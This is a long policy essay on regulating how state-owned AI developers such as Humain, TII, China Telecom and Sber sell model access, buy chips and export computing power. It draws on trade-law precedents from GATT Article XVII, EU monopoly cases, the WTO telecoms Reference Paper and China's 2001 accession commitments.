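# Conduct rules for state-owned AI developers: governing how they sell access, buy chips and export

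## What state-owned AI developers are, and what it means to regulate only their outside dealings

A state-owned AI developer is an organisation that builds artificial intelligence models and in which a government holds most of the shares or votes, or appoints most of the board. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, China and Russia each have at least one. These developers offer their models to outsiders, buy thousands of chips and have begun to market computing power abroad, so companies and governments in other countries have an interest in how they behave.

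Those other countries can respond in two broad ways. They can press for changes to the developer's ownership, financing or board, or they can regulate only how it treats the people it trades with. Trade law has taken the second approach to state trading companies since 1947. No treaty or statute applies that approach specifically to state-owned AI developers, so any claim about what existing rules require of them is an inference from rules written for other industries.

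### Four developers and their owners

Humain, in Saudi Arabia, is the clearest case. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services, AI models and applications. Its models include ALLaM, a large language model for Arabic. On 1 November 2026 PIF and the oil company Saudi Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49 percent of Humain and PIF was keeping 51 percent, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, plus its own AI and computing assets. The deal kept Humain entirely in state hands. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) describes PIF and Aramco as the country's "two heaviest state balance sheets".

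Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon family of models. One of the newest is Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size). TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body whose secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the UAE president, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. TII counts as a state-owned developer because it is part of the state, but a definition based only on shares would miss it because it has no headline shareholding like Humain's.

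The clearest examples in China are in the state telephone companies. The Xingchen AGI Lab, a research group at China Telecom, recently released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters. The lab pretrained it on a cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910C chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*. Anyone can download the model's weights, the learned parameters needed to run it. China Telecom is a listed company, and its *Annual Report 2023* names its parent group, China Telecommunications Corporation, as the controlling shareholder.

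Russia's example is Sber, formerly Sberbank, a bank that holds the largest share of the country's deposits and also builds the GigaChat language models and the Kandinsky models for images and video. It presented new versions of both in Moscow on 26 November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). The Russian Finance Ministry owns 50 percent of Sber's capital plus one voting share, but its share of the votes is slightly larger because preferred shares normally carry no vote. *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles for the payment*, from the Russian news agency AK&M, puts the capital at about 21.6 billion ordinary shares and 1 billion preferred shares. Half of that total is 11.3 billion shares, or about 52.3 percent of the ordinary shares. Nikolova's *Sberbank's controlling stake gets sold to Russian Ministry of Finance*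 gives the same figure, 52.32 percent, for the stake that the ministry bought from the central bank.

State ownership is a poor guide to whether a developer depends on state support. Humain's state shareholders are putting money into it, while Sber pays dividends to its state shareholder. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, told reporters that half of a record 786.9 billion roubles in dividends had gone to the treasury, according to TASS (2026).

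Conversely, many developers that depend on a government have no majority state owner. A state-backed developer is one that depends on state money, has a minority state stake or works under state direction. India's Sarvam AI may be one. The country's public AI programme supports domestic developers with money and computing power, and Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government could take a small stake in the company in return. State direction is harder to identify than state funding. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Beijing steers private laboratories through procurement, the allocation of computing power, partnerships with state enterprises and administrative guidance, and so has little need to own them. New government shareholdings in AI companies have made it more pressing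 to settle where ordinary regulation ends and state backing begins.

### Access, chips and exports

External conduct is how a developer deals with outsiders. For an AI developer, this means offering access to models, buying chips, and exporting models, computing power or equipment.

An access offer is the set of terms on which a developer makes a model available, including the price, any limits on use, who may be a customer and when the developer may withdraw the service. Sber's latest release is an example. Sber released its flagship GigaChat 4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it. It released the smaller GigaChat 4 37B under a licence that forbids commercial use, and it offers both models to business customers through a cloud catalogue. These terms come from Sber's own announcement, published by Business Standard as *Sber Unveils Next Generation of GigaChat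 4, Models Capable of Operating Autonomously* (2026). As Sber describes them, neither licence distinguishes between users by nationality. Once someone has downloaded the flagship, Sber also has few ways to treat them differently from other users. A duty of equal treatment would matter mostly for the hosted service, where the developer can still charge customers different prices, slow their service or cut them off.

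In the autumn of 2026, China Telecom issued a tender for "supernode" clusters, in which fast connections make the chips in many servers work as one large unit. The tender covers an estimated 5,248 AI servers in two configurations and sets high minimum requirements for computing power, according to *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that treats the purchase as a test of home-grown technology. An outside regulator would want to know whether a foreign chipmaker could have bid, and whether price and quality decided the award. This is hard to tell because American export controls already limit which chips a Chinese company can obtain, and VietTimes reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. A Chinese buyer that ends up with Huawei hardware may be following an instruction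 or choosing the best hardware available to it.

Humain provides an example of an export. On 21 October 2026, it and a partner, DataVolt, announced a preliminary agreement with Nebius, a foreign AI cloud company. Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity at a planned campus in Oxagon, on the Saudi coast, or half of the campus's first 100 megawatts. Builders measure data centres by their electricity supply because power limits how many chips they can run. The deal would count as an export even if no goods crossed a border, because a foreign company would be buying computing power from a state-owned seller. That company could ask why a rival got a lower price or an earlier place in the queue.

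### Correcting a price or replacing a board

Suppose a state laboratory charges a hospital in Nairobi twice what it charges a hospital in Lisbon for a model that reads chest scans. An authority could give either of two quite different orders.

It could tell the laboratory to justify the difference. That would be applying a conduct rule, which governs how an enterprise deals with outsiders but leaves its owner and internal governance unchanged. The duty in this case is non-discrimination, which means not treating comparable trading partners differently because of their nationality. A good justification might be that Lisbon buys ten times the volume, or that Nairobi wants the model on its own servers with an engineer on call. Trade lawyers call such reasons commercial considerations, meaning price, quality, availability and the other terms on which a business would normally buy or sell. If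 the laboratory has no reason of this sort, it has to change its terms.

The authority could instead order the laboratory to change its board, for example by replacing the health ministry's appointees with independent directors. This would be a structural rule, meaning one that changes a developer's ownership, financing, legal status or internal governance. In theory, a board free of the ministry would have no political reason to favour Lisbon. But the price Nairobi pays might not change, because either kind of board can approve a fair or an unjustified price. A structural order is more useful over a longer period, when the same ministry keeps causing the same kind of favouritism and nobody wants to litigate each invoice separately.

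Practical proposals often mix structural and conduct regulation. Kalash, writing about governments that take small stakes in AI firms, wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, with capped or suspended voting rights and either no state seats on the board or independent people in them. These are structural measures. He also wants government purchasing to stay competitive, with open tenders and audit trails, which is conduct regulation with the state as the buyer. He worries that one government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. Separating those roles takes structural change, which a government can make to its own holdings whenever it likes but would find harder to impose on another government.

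### Why choose conduct

The main reason to regulate only conduct is that governments which build their own AI do so largely to control it. When PIF announced the plan to bring Aramco into Humain in October 2025, it stated in the headline that it would keep the majority, even though the incoming partner was another Saudi state company. Al Bannai, presenting TII's new models, spoke of the freedom to "set our own priorities". Official Chinese policy calls for systems that are "self-reliant and controllable", according to The Cairo Review's essay. It is hard to imagine Riyadh signing a treaty that obliged PIF to sell down its 51 percent, or Beijing signing one that let foreigners vet the directors of China Telecom. This inference seems safe, though it is drawn from how these governments behave at home, and none of the examples involves a government refusing a foreign demand.

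Dealings with outsiders also leave much more of a record than a minister's telephone call to a chairman. A tender has a specification, a licence has a text, and a sale of data-centre capacity has a contract. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has told EnterpriseAM that the company plans to sign up customers first and then use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors, so those contracts will have to satisfy lenders. These records are not always public. When China Telecom's AI subsidiary agreed in October 2026 to build products with the Beijing startup ModelBest, the two companies did not disclose the financial terms, as ChinaTechNews reported in *China Telecom Just Made a Massive AI Bet to Put Smart Tech* (2026). A conduct rule would be hard to enforce without a right to see the contracts.

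The same duty can also bind private firms. Any seller can explain why it charged two hospitals different prices, but an order to replace government-appointed directors cannot apply to a company that has none. This matters more in AI than it did for grain or telephones, because governments now direct laboratories they do not own. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the contest in the United States has moved from ownership to authority over when a model is safe enough to release and, increasingly, who may use the most capable models. A rule that applied only above 50 percent state ownership would cover Humain but not the privately owned laboratories that governments direct.

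The main doubt about conduct rules is that they may miss the state support and direction behind a developer's conduct. If Humain charged every foreign customer the same very low price, it would pass any test of non-discrimination. Yet the price might be low only because its state shareholders had supplied the capital and one of them, Aramco, was also a large customer. Trade negotiators call this non-commercial assistance, meaning support that an enterprise receives because the state owns or controls it, such as cheap loans or guarantees. A competitor that had to borrow at market rates would lose the sale, and no customer would have a complaint. But the arrangement might also be proper, since Aramco expects attractive margins from the partnership and a private investor might have made the same investment. Nobody can tell a subsidy from an investment by reading the customer's contract. That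 requires examining the financing, which a pure conduct rule does not cover. State direction is similarly hard to detect, because a developer told whose chips to buy could still issue a tender with impeccable technical specifications.

### The trade-law vocabulary

Most of the experience with conduct rules for state companies comes from trade law, which has its own institutions and terms.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in Geneva in 1995, administers treaties that limit how its more than 160 members treat one another's trade. It grew out of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose text is still part of WTO law. Only governments can bring complaints there, and only against other governments, so a chipmaker with a grievance against a state laboratory must persuade its own government to take up the case.

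If talks between the two governments fail, a temporary panel, usually of three trade specialists, examines the facts and reports on whether the accused government broke its commitments.

The Appellate Body, a standing tribunal with seven seats, hears appeals from panel rulings on points of law. It lost the quorum it needs to take new cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. Since then, a government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody is there to hear.

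Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a WTO member to give every other member trade terms as good as the best it gives any country. If a government lets one country's AI servers in without tariffs, it must do the same for similar servers from every other member, unless an exception such as a free-trade agreement applies.

National treatment is the duty to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones once they have entered the market. A law that taxed imported AI chips more heavily than local ones would break it. For services, which probably include access to a model over the internet, the duty applies only in the sectors each member has listed, subject to any limits in its list.

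Nearly all of these duties have a security exception, a treaty clause that lets a state set them aside to protect its essential security interests. Governments increasingly describe advanced chips and the most capable models as matters of essential security, so the exception could exempt much of the conduct that a rule for AI developers would cover.

Most-favoured-nation and national treatment rules bind governments, which leaves a gap. A government that may not tax foreign chips more heavily than domestic ones could own the company that buys chips and have it quietly pass over the foreign ones. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade addresses this gap with a separate duty covering state trading enterprises. A state trading enterprise is a state enterprise, or a private one with exclusive or special privileges, that affects imports or exports through its purchases or sales.

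## 1947 to 1997: the first duties on state trading companies and network monopolies

Suppose a government promises never to charge a tariff above 10 percent on imported rice, and also owns the only company allowed to import it. The company buys a tonne abroad for $400, pays $40 in duty and resells it for $700, while local farmers charge $600. The government has kept its promise, but foreign growers get nothing from it. Fawcett described this problem in *State Trading and International Organization* in the late 1950s, when he was general counsel of the International Monetary Fund. He also described how a government could make a tariff cut worthless without charging a monopoly price. It could lower its tariff for one country, have its state trader buy the goods from another country that still faced the high tariff, and then refund the duty to the trader.

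A state trading company can keep foreign goods out without a quota by declining to buy them, and it can sell more cheaply abroad than at home without an export subsidy. The negotiators who drafted limits on tariffs, quotas and subsidies in 1946 and 1947 therefore also had to stop governments from using such companies to achieve the same effects.

The 1947 rules had precedents in earlier treaties. Fawcett traces a series of them back to a 1927 commercial agreement between the Soviet Union and Latvia. These treaties tried two remedies. In one, the Soviet side promised to buy a fixed quantity of goods. In the other, both sides promised to let only commercial and financial considerations guide their trade. A 1938 agreement between Britain and the United States was more specific, requiring a state monopoly to buy as a private company would if it cared only about getting the best terms.

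### Why the drafters left ownership alone

After the Second World War, state trading was too common for a general trade agreement to forbid it. Some governments had long run monopolies in tobacco, salt or matches to raise revenue, and others bought all the raw cotton their factories needed. American planners had a modest aim in 1945. A document published by the U.S. State Department lists relaxing "restrictionist practices by state-trading enterprises" among the goals for the coming negotiations.

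State trading also had defenders. Gilpin (1947), in *The Place of State Buying and Selling in Free World Trading*, thought it gave producers stable markets and consumers stable supplies. Gilpin worked for the United Nations trade secretariat in Geneva but was giving a personal view. He thought the main drawback was political, because state trading brings commerce closer to government. He also worried that if a small country sold 10 or 15 percent of its exports to a powerful neighbour under a five-year deal, the neighbour could drive a hard bargain at renewal.

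The GATT's drafters accepted state trading companies and regulated their behaviour, and later GATT bodies confirmed that choice. A committee agreed in 1964 that nothing in the rules prevented a government from setting up a state trading enterprise. In 1989 a panel applied the same idea to South Korea, where one organisation had the sole right to import beef. The United States argued that domestic producers controlled the organisation and that this was itself an import restriction. The panel disagreed because GATT rules did not cover the organisation or management of import monopolies, "but only their operations and effects on trade", as the WTO's *Article XVII State Trading Enterprises* records. It still found that the limits the organisation administered on beef imports broke GATT rules, so Korea could let domestic producers influence the importer only if the importer stopped restricting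 imports in ways the rules forbade.

A 1992 panel made the same distinction for Canadian beer. Canada could give provincial liquor boards a monopoly over importing, delivering and selling beer, but it could not let domestic brewers deliver their own beer while forcing foreign brewers to use the boards.

Regulating behaviour worked less well for a country whose government ran all its foreign trade. The first American draft had a separate article for such countries, under which they would negotiate a minimum value of imports. The negotiators dropped this article in Geneva in 1947, when no such country was taking part. The Soviet Union had declined to join the preparatory talks. The problem came back when communist countries applied to join GATT. Poland's foreign trade plan determined its imports, so a promise to cut tariffs would have been worthless. Its 1967 terms of entry provided for annual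 talks on import targets instead. Romania promised in 1971 to increase its imports from GATT members at least as fast as its five-year plans increased imports overall.

### How Article XVII works

The duties the drafters settled on are in Article XVII of GATT. They fall on governments, each of which undertakes that its state enterprises will behave in a certain way.

**Who is covered.** The article applies to any state enterprise, wherever it is located, and to any other enterprise to which a government has granted "exclusive or special privileges", formally or in effect. The American draft defined a state enterprise as one whose operations the government substantially controlled. Negotiators later removed that definition, and a sub-committee at the Havana conference of 1947 and 1948 recorded its understanding that the term included any government agency that buys or sells. On that understanding,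 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute would count if it traded in goods, even though it has no shareholders.

A private developer would count as a state trading company only if it had the necessary privileges. The official notes to the article exclude some measures, such as quality standards for foreign trade, and rights to exploit natural resources that give the government no control over the company's trading. They do not settle whether priority access to a state's computing power would qualify, but it might if only one developer had that priority and it gave the developer real influence over imports or exports.

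A covered enterprise must follow the general principles of non-discriminatory treatment that GATT applies to government measures affecting private traders. This clearly includes most-favoured-nation treatment, so the enterprise may not favour one foreign country over another. It is less clear whether it includes national treatment, which would require the enterprise to treat imported and domestic products alike. Negotiators in Geneva said that it did not. A 1984 panel on Canada's foreign investment law "saw great force" in that view, but neither it nor a 1988 panel on Canadian liquor boards decided the question. To settle it, the United States proposed in 1989 that state traders should give national treatment, as SUNS (1989), a trade news service, reported.

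The gap matters for chips. If China Telecom passed over an American chip for a Korean one because of its nationality, it would be discriminating between foreign suppliers. If it chose Huawei's chip over both, the complaint would be about national treatment, and Article XVII might offer no remedy. Another GATT article might help, but only if the complainant could show that the article applied to a state company's purchasing decisions.

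The enterprise must buy and sell solely on commercial considerations, such as price and quality. It may charge different prices in different export markets if supply and demand explain the difference. A buyer may also take into account a tied loan, which the borrower must spend in the lender's country. This is a generous concession, because a government that wants to sell its own country's chips for political reasons can offer cheap tied loans, which buyers can then count as a commercial reason to choose those chips.

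The 1984 panel narrowed the duty further by holding that the commercial test only defines what non-discrimination requires, so a complainant must first show that the conduct falls within the scope of non-discrimination. The Appellate Body later took a similar view in the Canadian wheat case. The panel applied this reasoning to Canadian rules that made foreign investors promise to export part of their output. Even if those promises made no commercial sense, no GATT rule forbids a government to require exports or obliges it to stop companies from dumping goods abroad. For the same reason, a state laboratory that sold equipment at a loss to all foreign buyers alike would probably not breach Article XVII.

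The economist Jacob Viner had raised a more basic objection before GATT existed, and Fawcett repeats it. A state monopoly that is the only buyer in its country can push each supplier down to the lowest price that supplier will accept. It then pays different suppliers different prices, just as a profit-seeking monopolist would. The commercial test does little to restrain such a buyer, because discriminating between suppliers makes commercial sense.

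**Adequate opportunity to compete.** A state enterprise must give enterprises from other GATT countries an adequate chance to compete for its purchases and sales, "in accordance with customary business practice". The negotiators understood "customary" to mean customary in the particular line of trade. A state developer might therefore not need to hold an open tender for chips if large private buyers normally negotiate privately to reserve supplies. It would still need to give comparable foreign suppliers a real chance to negotiate.

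**Government purchases.** These duties do not apply to imports for the government's own use, as long as the products are not for resale or for making goods to sell. Such imports are subject only to a duty of "fair and equitable treatment". The drafters considered covering them fully but gave up because so many countries legally required public bodies to buy national products that the exceptions would have been almost as wide as the rule. A government research institute that bought chips for a ministry's internal model could plausibly use this exemption. A state company renting computing power to outside customers would have a weaker claim, although the article's reference to making "goods" does not fit a service business well.

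Article XVII also forbids a government to prevent any enterprise under its jurisdiction, public or private, from following the principles of non-discrimination and commercial trade. This clause might have become a strong rule against state direction of private firms, but the 1984 panel tied it to non-discrimination as well.

### The weak record on notification

None of these duties is easy to enforce when a state company holds the evidence. Article XVII originally required no reporting, and Fawcett calls the early promises "pious undertakings". GATT members added amendments, which took effect in 1957, requiring governments to report the products that their state traders imported or exported. If a monopoly imported a product on which the government had made no tariff promise, a country with a substantial trade in that product could also ask the government to disclose the mark-up. In the rice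 example, the mark-up is the resale price minus the landed cost, taxes, distribution costs and a reasonable profit.

Governments made little use of these tools. A 1987 GATT secretariat note found that members had rarely asked for mark-up figures, and it found no sign that any had used a separate power to demand information about a state enterprise's operations. The rules also let governments withhold confidential information if disclosure would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests.

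Disputes over who had to report made things worse. In 1986 Canada asked why Hungary had notified no state traders. Hungary's communist government replied that its firms acted according to their competitive position, without administrative supervision, and that the form of ownership had no bearing on Article XVII. The exchange shows how much a conduct rule depends on the owner's account of how its companies work.

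The agreements that created the WTO tightened the procedure. Governments must now report an enterprise if it has special rights and can use them, through its purchases or sales, to influence the level or direction of trade, even if it has traded nothing. They must submit a full new notification every two years, according to *State Trading Enterprises*, a page by the Office of the US Trade Representative. A member that thinks another has left something out, and cannot settle the matter with it directly, can file a counter-notification with the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods. A working party then reviews it. Mastromatteo (2017) notes in *WTO and SOEs* that the working party had by then reviewed only one, a US filing about China from August 2014. Mastromatteo, who worked in the WTO secretariat but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the disciplines on state trading "relatively limited".

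Missing notifications are a problem across the WTO. Members had met 78.7 percent of their notification duties by the end of 2025, up from 77.6 percent in 2024, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*. That figure is for notifications overall, and the rate for state trading could be higher or lower. A duty for AI developers to report access terms would need a stronger incentive than Article XVII provides, because a government that reports nothing under that article mostly faces questions from other governments.

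### How Sweden kept its alcohol monopoly

European governments wrote a tougher version of the conduct rule ten years after GATT. Article 37 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, required member states to adjust their commercial monopolies over a twelve-year transition, so that by its end no discrimination remained between nationals of member states in the supply or marketing of goods. The article covered any body through which a state controlled, directed or appreciably influenced trade between members. It also put the European Commission in charge of supervising the changes, whereas GATT had no institution to do so. After two renumberings, the provision is again Article 37, now in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

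The word "adjust" left open whether a monopoly could survive. In Sweden, the question arose over Systembolaget, the state company with the sole right to sell most alcohol in shops. Soon after Sweden joined the EU in 1995, a shopkeeper named Harry Franzén was on trial in a local court for selling wine without a licence. He argued that the monopoly broke EU law. The court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in *Criminal proceedings against Harry Franzén* (1997).

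The judges allowed the retail monopoly to continue. They accepted that Sweden was pursuing a public health aim, and then examined how Systembolaget treated foreign drinks. *Sweden Keeps Its License* (James, 1997) quotes the ruling that Systembolaget's methods of choosing products were "neither discriminatory nor liable to put imported products at a disadvantage". Systembolaget also had to give reasons when it refused a product, and the supplier could challenge the refusal before an independent board.

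However, the court found that Swedish law created a barrier to trade by allowing only licensed traders to import alcohol, as European Voice (1997) reported. In June 2007 the court also ruled that measures protecting the monopoly's position in imports were disproportionate to the health aim, but it left the sales monopoly intact, according to Agence Europe's *Monopoly on alcohol imports into Sweden is not compatible with Community law* (2007).

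Franzén is useful for AI because the court examined the whole process by which a state company chose whom to deal with, including the right to be given reasons for a refusal. A state developer that limited a dangerous model to vetted customers could defend itself in a similar way if it vetted everyone by the same published criteria. The court's approval may not last, though. Butler's 2022 report *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden* finds that changes in Swedish policy and EU law have made the monopoly's compatibility with that law questionable. A state company that passes a conduct test can later fail it because its practices have changed.

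### Government guidance to Japanese chipmakers

The rules on monopolies apply when the state acts through an enterprise that it owns or has given special privileges. But in the 1980s Japan influenced the export prices of private semiconductor companies without owning them. It had promised the United States in 1986 that it would act against exports of cheap chips, including exports to countries other than the United States. The European Economic Community, whose manufacturers had to buy Japanese chips, complained that the Japanese government was keeping prices up.

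Japan replied that it had imposed no restriction. Its trade ministry had asked companies not to export below their own costs and had monitored them, but no law forbade such sales. Japan said the companies were acting in their own interests.

Article XI, GATT's ban on export restrictions, covers "other measures" as well as quotas and licences. Starting from this wording, the 1988 panel concluded that a government could break the article without issuing a binding order if two conditions were met. There had to be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had enough incentive, or faced enough of a penalty, to follow the government's wishes, and the restriction had to depend essentially on government action.

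The evidence satisfied both tests. The ministry made direct requests to the exporters, and the law required them to report their export prices. Officials compared each company's prices with its costs and used forecasts of supply and demand to influence production. A company thinking of undercutting the others knew that the ministry would see the price and disapprove. The panel decided that this system differed from formal export control only in form. It also found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were an unlawful restriction.

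The Community had also relied on Article XVII's ban on preventing enterprises from trading commercially. The panel did not rule on that claim because it had already found a breach of Article XI. The case therefore supports treating government guidance to a private company as a state measure, but it does not show how Article XVII applies to such guidance. It is the closest early precedent for a government that tells a private AI developer where it may sell chips. A complainant would need evidence of pressure, because a request that companies felt free to ignore would fail the panel's tests.

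### Network monopolies and the price of a connection

The drafters of GATT's Article XVII deliberately left services out. The American draft had covered purchases and sales of "any product or service", but negotiators in London narrowed it to goods in 1946. Services did not get their own treaty until 1995, when the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) took effect. The WTO administers both agreements.

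Article VIII of GATS adapts the conduct rule to public and private monopolies that supply services. The government must ensure that the monopoly respects most-favoured-nation treatment and any promises the government has made for that sector. It must also stop the monopoly from abusing its position when it competes in another market covered by those promises. For example, a national telephone monopoly that also sells online data services could abuse its position by charging rival data companies extra for the telephone lines they need. The article also covers exclusive suppliers, meaning a small group that the government has authorised and largely shielded from competition with one another.

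A general ban on abuse was too vague for telephone networks. A new company needs interconnection, a link that lets its customers call the customers of the established network. The established company can make that link expensive, slow or technically awkward. Governments negotiating on telecommunications in 1996 therefore wrote a short set of rules called the Reference Paper. Most of the governments that joined the resulting 1997 deal attached all or part of the paper to their WTO commitments, which made those rules binding on them.

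The Reference Paper applies to a major supplier, defined as one that can materially affect price and supply in a basic telecommunications market. That power must come from its market position or from control of essential facilities, which are parts of the network that competitors cannot feasibly replace. Ownership is irrelevant. A major supplier must provide interconnection on these terms:

- Its terms, rates and quality must be non-discriminatory, and the quality must be no worse than it gives its own services or affiliates.
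- Its rates must be "cost-oriented", transparent and reasonable.
- It must separate the parts of its service enough that a competitor does not pay for equipment it does not need.
- It must publish either its interconnection agreements or a reference interconnection offer.

That last duty introduced trade law to the reference offer, a published standard set of access terms that any qualifying customer can accept. With a reference offer, a small competitor doesn't have to negotiate blindly with a company that knows what everyone else pays. A regulator can also compare a secret deal with the public terms. The Reference Paper further requires governments to provide an independent body for interconnection disputes and to keep the telecommunications regulator separate from every supplier. These requirements go a little beyond conduct, but they reorganise the regulator and do not change who owns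 the telephone company.

A WTO panel tested these duties in *Mexico – Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services* (2004). The United States had complained about Telmex, Mexico's dominant telephone company, which the government had privatised in 1990. From 2002 Telmex charged American carriers 5.5 US cents a minute to complete calls from the United States to Mexico City, Guadalajara and Monterrey, 8.5 cents for about 200 other cities and 11.75 cents for the rest of the country.

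The panel accepted that a "cost-oriented" rate need not equal cost exactly, but held that it must relate to the cost of supplying the interconnection itself. Mexico could not justify a higher rate by pointing to the general expense of developing its telephone network. To estimate the cost of interconnection, the panel added up what Telmex charged Mexican carriers for the same parts of the network, such as local switches and long-distance lines. It then compared the total with the price for American carriers.

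Suppose a Mexican carrier pays 1 cent for a local switch and 2 cents for a long-distance line. If an American carrier pays 6 cents to use the same equipment, Telmex would have to identify 3 cents of extra cost. In the real case, the panel found that the charges to American carriers were well above the cost-oriented level and that Mexico had broken its commitments.

The panel also examined Mexico's rules, which let the carrier with the most outgoing traffic, in practice Telmex, negotiate the rate for incoming calls. Every other Mexican carrier had to charge the same rate, and the carriers shared incoming calls in proportion to the calls they sent out. The panel treated this as price-fixing and market-sharing, and did not excuse it because the government had ordered it. As with the Japanese chipmakers, the government was responsible for what it had made private companies do.

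### What carries over to an access offer

None of these rules applies neatly to a state developer that sells access to its model. Article XVII covers chips and servers, but access over the internet is probably a service. GATS Article VIII covers services only when they come from a monopoly or a protected group of suppliers, and a customer of Sber's GigaChat can usually choose another model. The Reference Paper covers only basic telecommunications.

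The duty to publish terms would carry over most easily to AI. A state developer could issue a reference offer stating its price per unit of use, speed limits, eligible customers and notice period for withdrawing service. It could then justify any departure, such as a discount for a hospital that commits to a large volume. Comparing the treatment of outside customers with that of affiliates would also help, because a developer that sells its own medical software might give that software faster access than a foreign competitor gets. Comparing only outside customers with one another would not reveal this. The duty to offer services separately could stop a developer from forcing customers who want only the model to rent data-centre capacity as well.

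Cost-oriented pricing would be much harder to apply to AI models than to telephone links. Most of the cost of a telephone link is identifiable equipment, and Telmex already sold the same components at home. A model's developer spends a large sum on training before it has any customers. A hypothetical model might cost $300 million to train and $2 to run for every million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. If customers use 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, training adds $3 per million and the full cost is $5. If they use 300 trillion, training adds only $1 and the full cost is $3. A regulator would have to forecast demand to judge whether a price of $5 was fair.

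The case for controlling the price is also weaker for AI models. A telephone company can reach the established network's customers only by connecting to that network, but a hospital choosing a model to read chest scans does not need the one other hospitals use. If several models do the job, the hospital can refuse an excessive price and choose another. A duty to base prices on cost would make more sense for a model with no close substitute, or where a government had required hospitals to use one developer.

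Models also change faster than telephone connections. A developer can replace a model, alter its safety limits or make it slower without changing the published price. An access offer would therefore have to specify the version and the level of service, and give customers time to test a replacement before the developer withdraws the old model.

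## 2000 to 2004: China's accession promises and the Canadian wheat ruling

Article XVII mentions both non-discrimination and commercial considerations. By 2000 it was still uncertain whether a state importer would break it by ignoring commercial considerations without discriminating. For example, an importer that picked its foreign suppliers by drawing lots would not treat any country worse because of its nationality, but no sensible business would buy that way. The 1984 panel on Canada's investment law had made discrimination the starting point. A WTO panel on South Korean beef then seemed to take the opposite view.

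The United States and Australia brought new complaints about Korea's state beef importer, whose monopoly an earlier panel had examined in 1989. The panel that heard them described non-discrimination as the importer's general obligation, and thought it included at least most-favoured-nation and national treatment. It treated price, availability and similar factors as aids for judging whether the importer had discriminated. But it wrote that a purchase not based on commercial considerations "would also suffice to show a violation", which would mean that an importer choosing its suppliers by lot broke the rule.

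Nobody appealed this part of the Korean decision, so the sentence stood until the Appellate Body examined it in the WTO's *Canada* (2004), a report on Canadian wheat. By then China had joined the WTO and made promises about its state companies that went well beyond Article XVII.

### What China promised in 2001

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. During the entry talks, other governments said they were worried that Chinese officials would keep guiding what state companies bought and sold. China responded in two documents.

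Section 6 of China's Accession Protocol, the treaty setting out its terms of entry to the WTO, requires China to make the import purchasing procedures of its state trading enterprises fully transparent. China must also not influence or direct these enterprises on the quantity, value or country of origin of the goods they buy or sell, except as WTO rules allow. These duties cover few companies, because China agreed to open most foreign trade to all enterprises within three years and kept state trading only for listed goods. The protocol's annex on imports lists crude oil and cotton, for example, but not chips. Even for crude oil, China agreed to let other traders import 7.2 million tonnes on accession, rising by 15 percent a year.

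Paragraph 46 of the WTO working party report, the record of the entry talks, is much broader. China promised there that all "state-owned and state-invested enterprises" would buy and sell solely on commercial considerations. Foreign companies would have an adequate opportunity to compete, on non-discriminatory terms, to sell to these enterprises and to buy from them. The government would not influence the enterprises' commercial decisions "directly or indirectly", again except in ways consistent with WTO rules.

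Paragraph 46 sets no minimum for the state's investment. It plainly covers China Telecom, and it might cover a laboratory in which the state holds 5 percent. In *Unpacking the Black Box of China's State Capitalism*, Du (2023) puts the number of state-owned enterprises in China at more than 150,000, excluding companies with smaller state stakes, and describes a blurred boundary between state companies and large, successful private ones. Paragraph 46 would not cover a private laboratory without any state investment, even if officials steered it closely.

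The promise not to influence decisions covers the government's own behaviour. In the Japanese semiconductor case, the complainant had to show that official requests carried enough pressure to count as a restriction. A government complaining under paragraph 46 could argue that even indirect influence breaks the promise. That would help it challenge official guidance on whose chips to buy, though it would still have to prove that the influence happened.

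Paragraph 47 helps fill Article XVII's gap on national treatment. GATT's national treatment rule exempts goods that governments buy for their own use. Other members feared that China would stretch this exemption to cover whatever state companies bought. China therefore agreed that what a state company buys to sell commercially, or to produce things for commercial sale, does not count as government procurement, so national treatment applies to these purchases, as do the corresponding duties for services.

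A complainant could therefore rely on paragraph 47 if China Telecom bought servers for a commercial cloud service and rejected foreign chips because they were foreign. But the promise binds only China. A chipmaker with the same grievance against Humain would have to rely on Article XVII and on whatever Saudi Arabia promised when it joined the WTO in 2005.

Only some passages in the working party report bind China. In paragraph 43, for instance, China's representative stated that state banks lent to state companies exclusively on market terms, but China did not promise that this would remain true. Paragraphs 46 and 47 end with a note that the working party had recorded China's "commitments", and the protocol makes those paragraphs part of the WTO Agreement for China. Another member can therefore bring a case over them, as it could over GATT.

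WTO judges have enforced other promises in the protocol. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled that China could not use GATT's general exceptions to justify raw-material export duties that the protocol forbade. But no panel seems to have ruled on what paragraph 46 requires of a state company.

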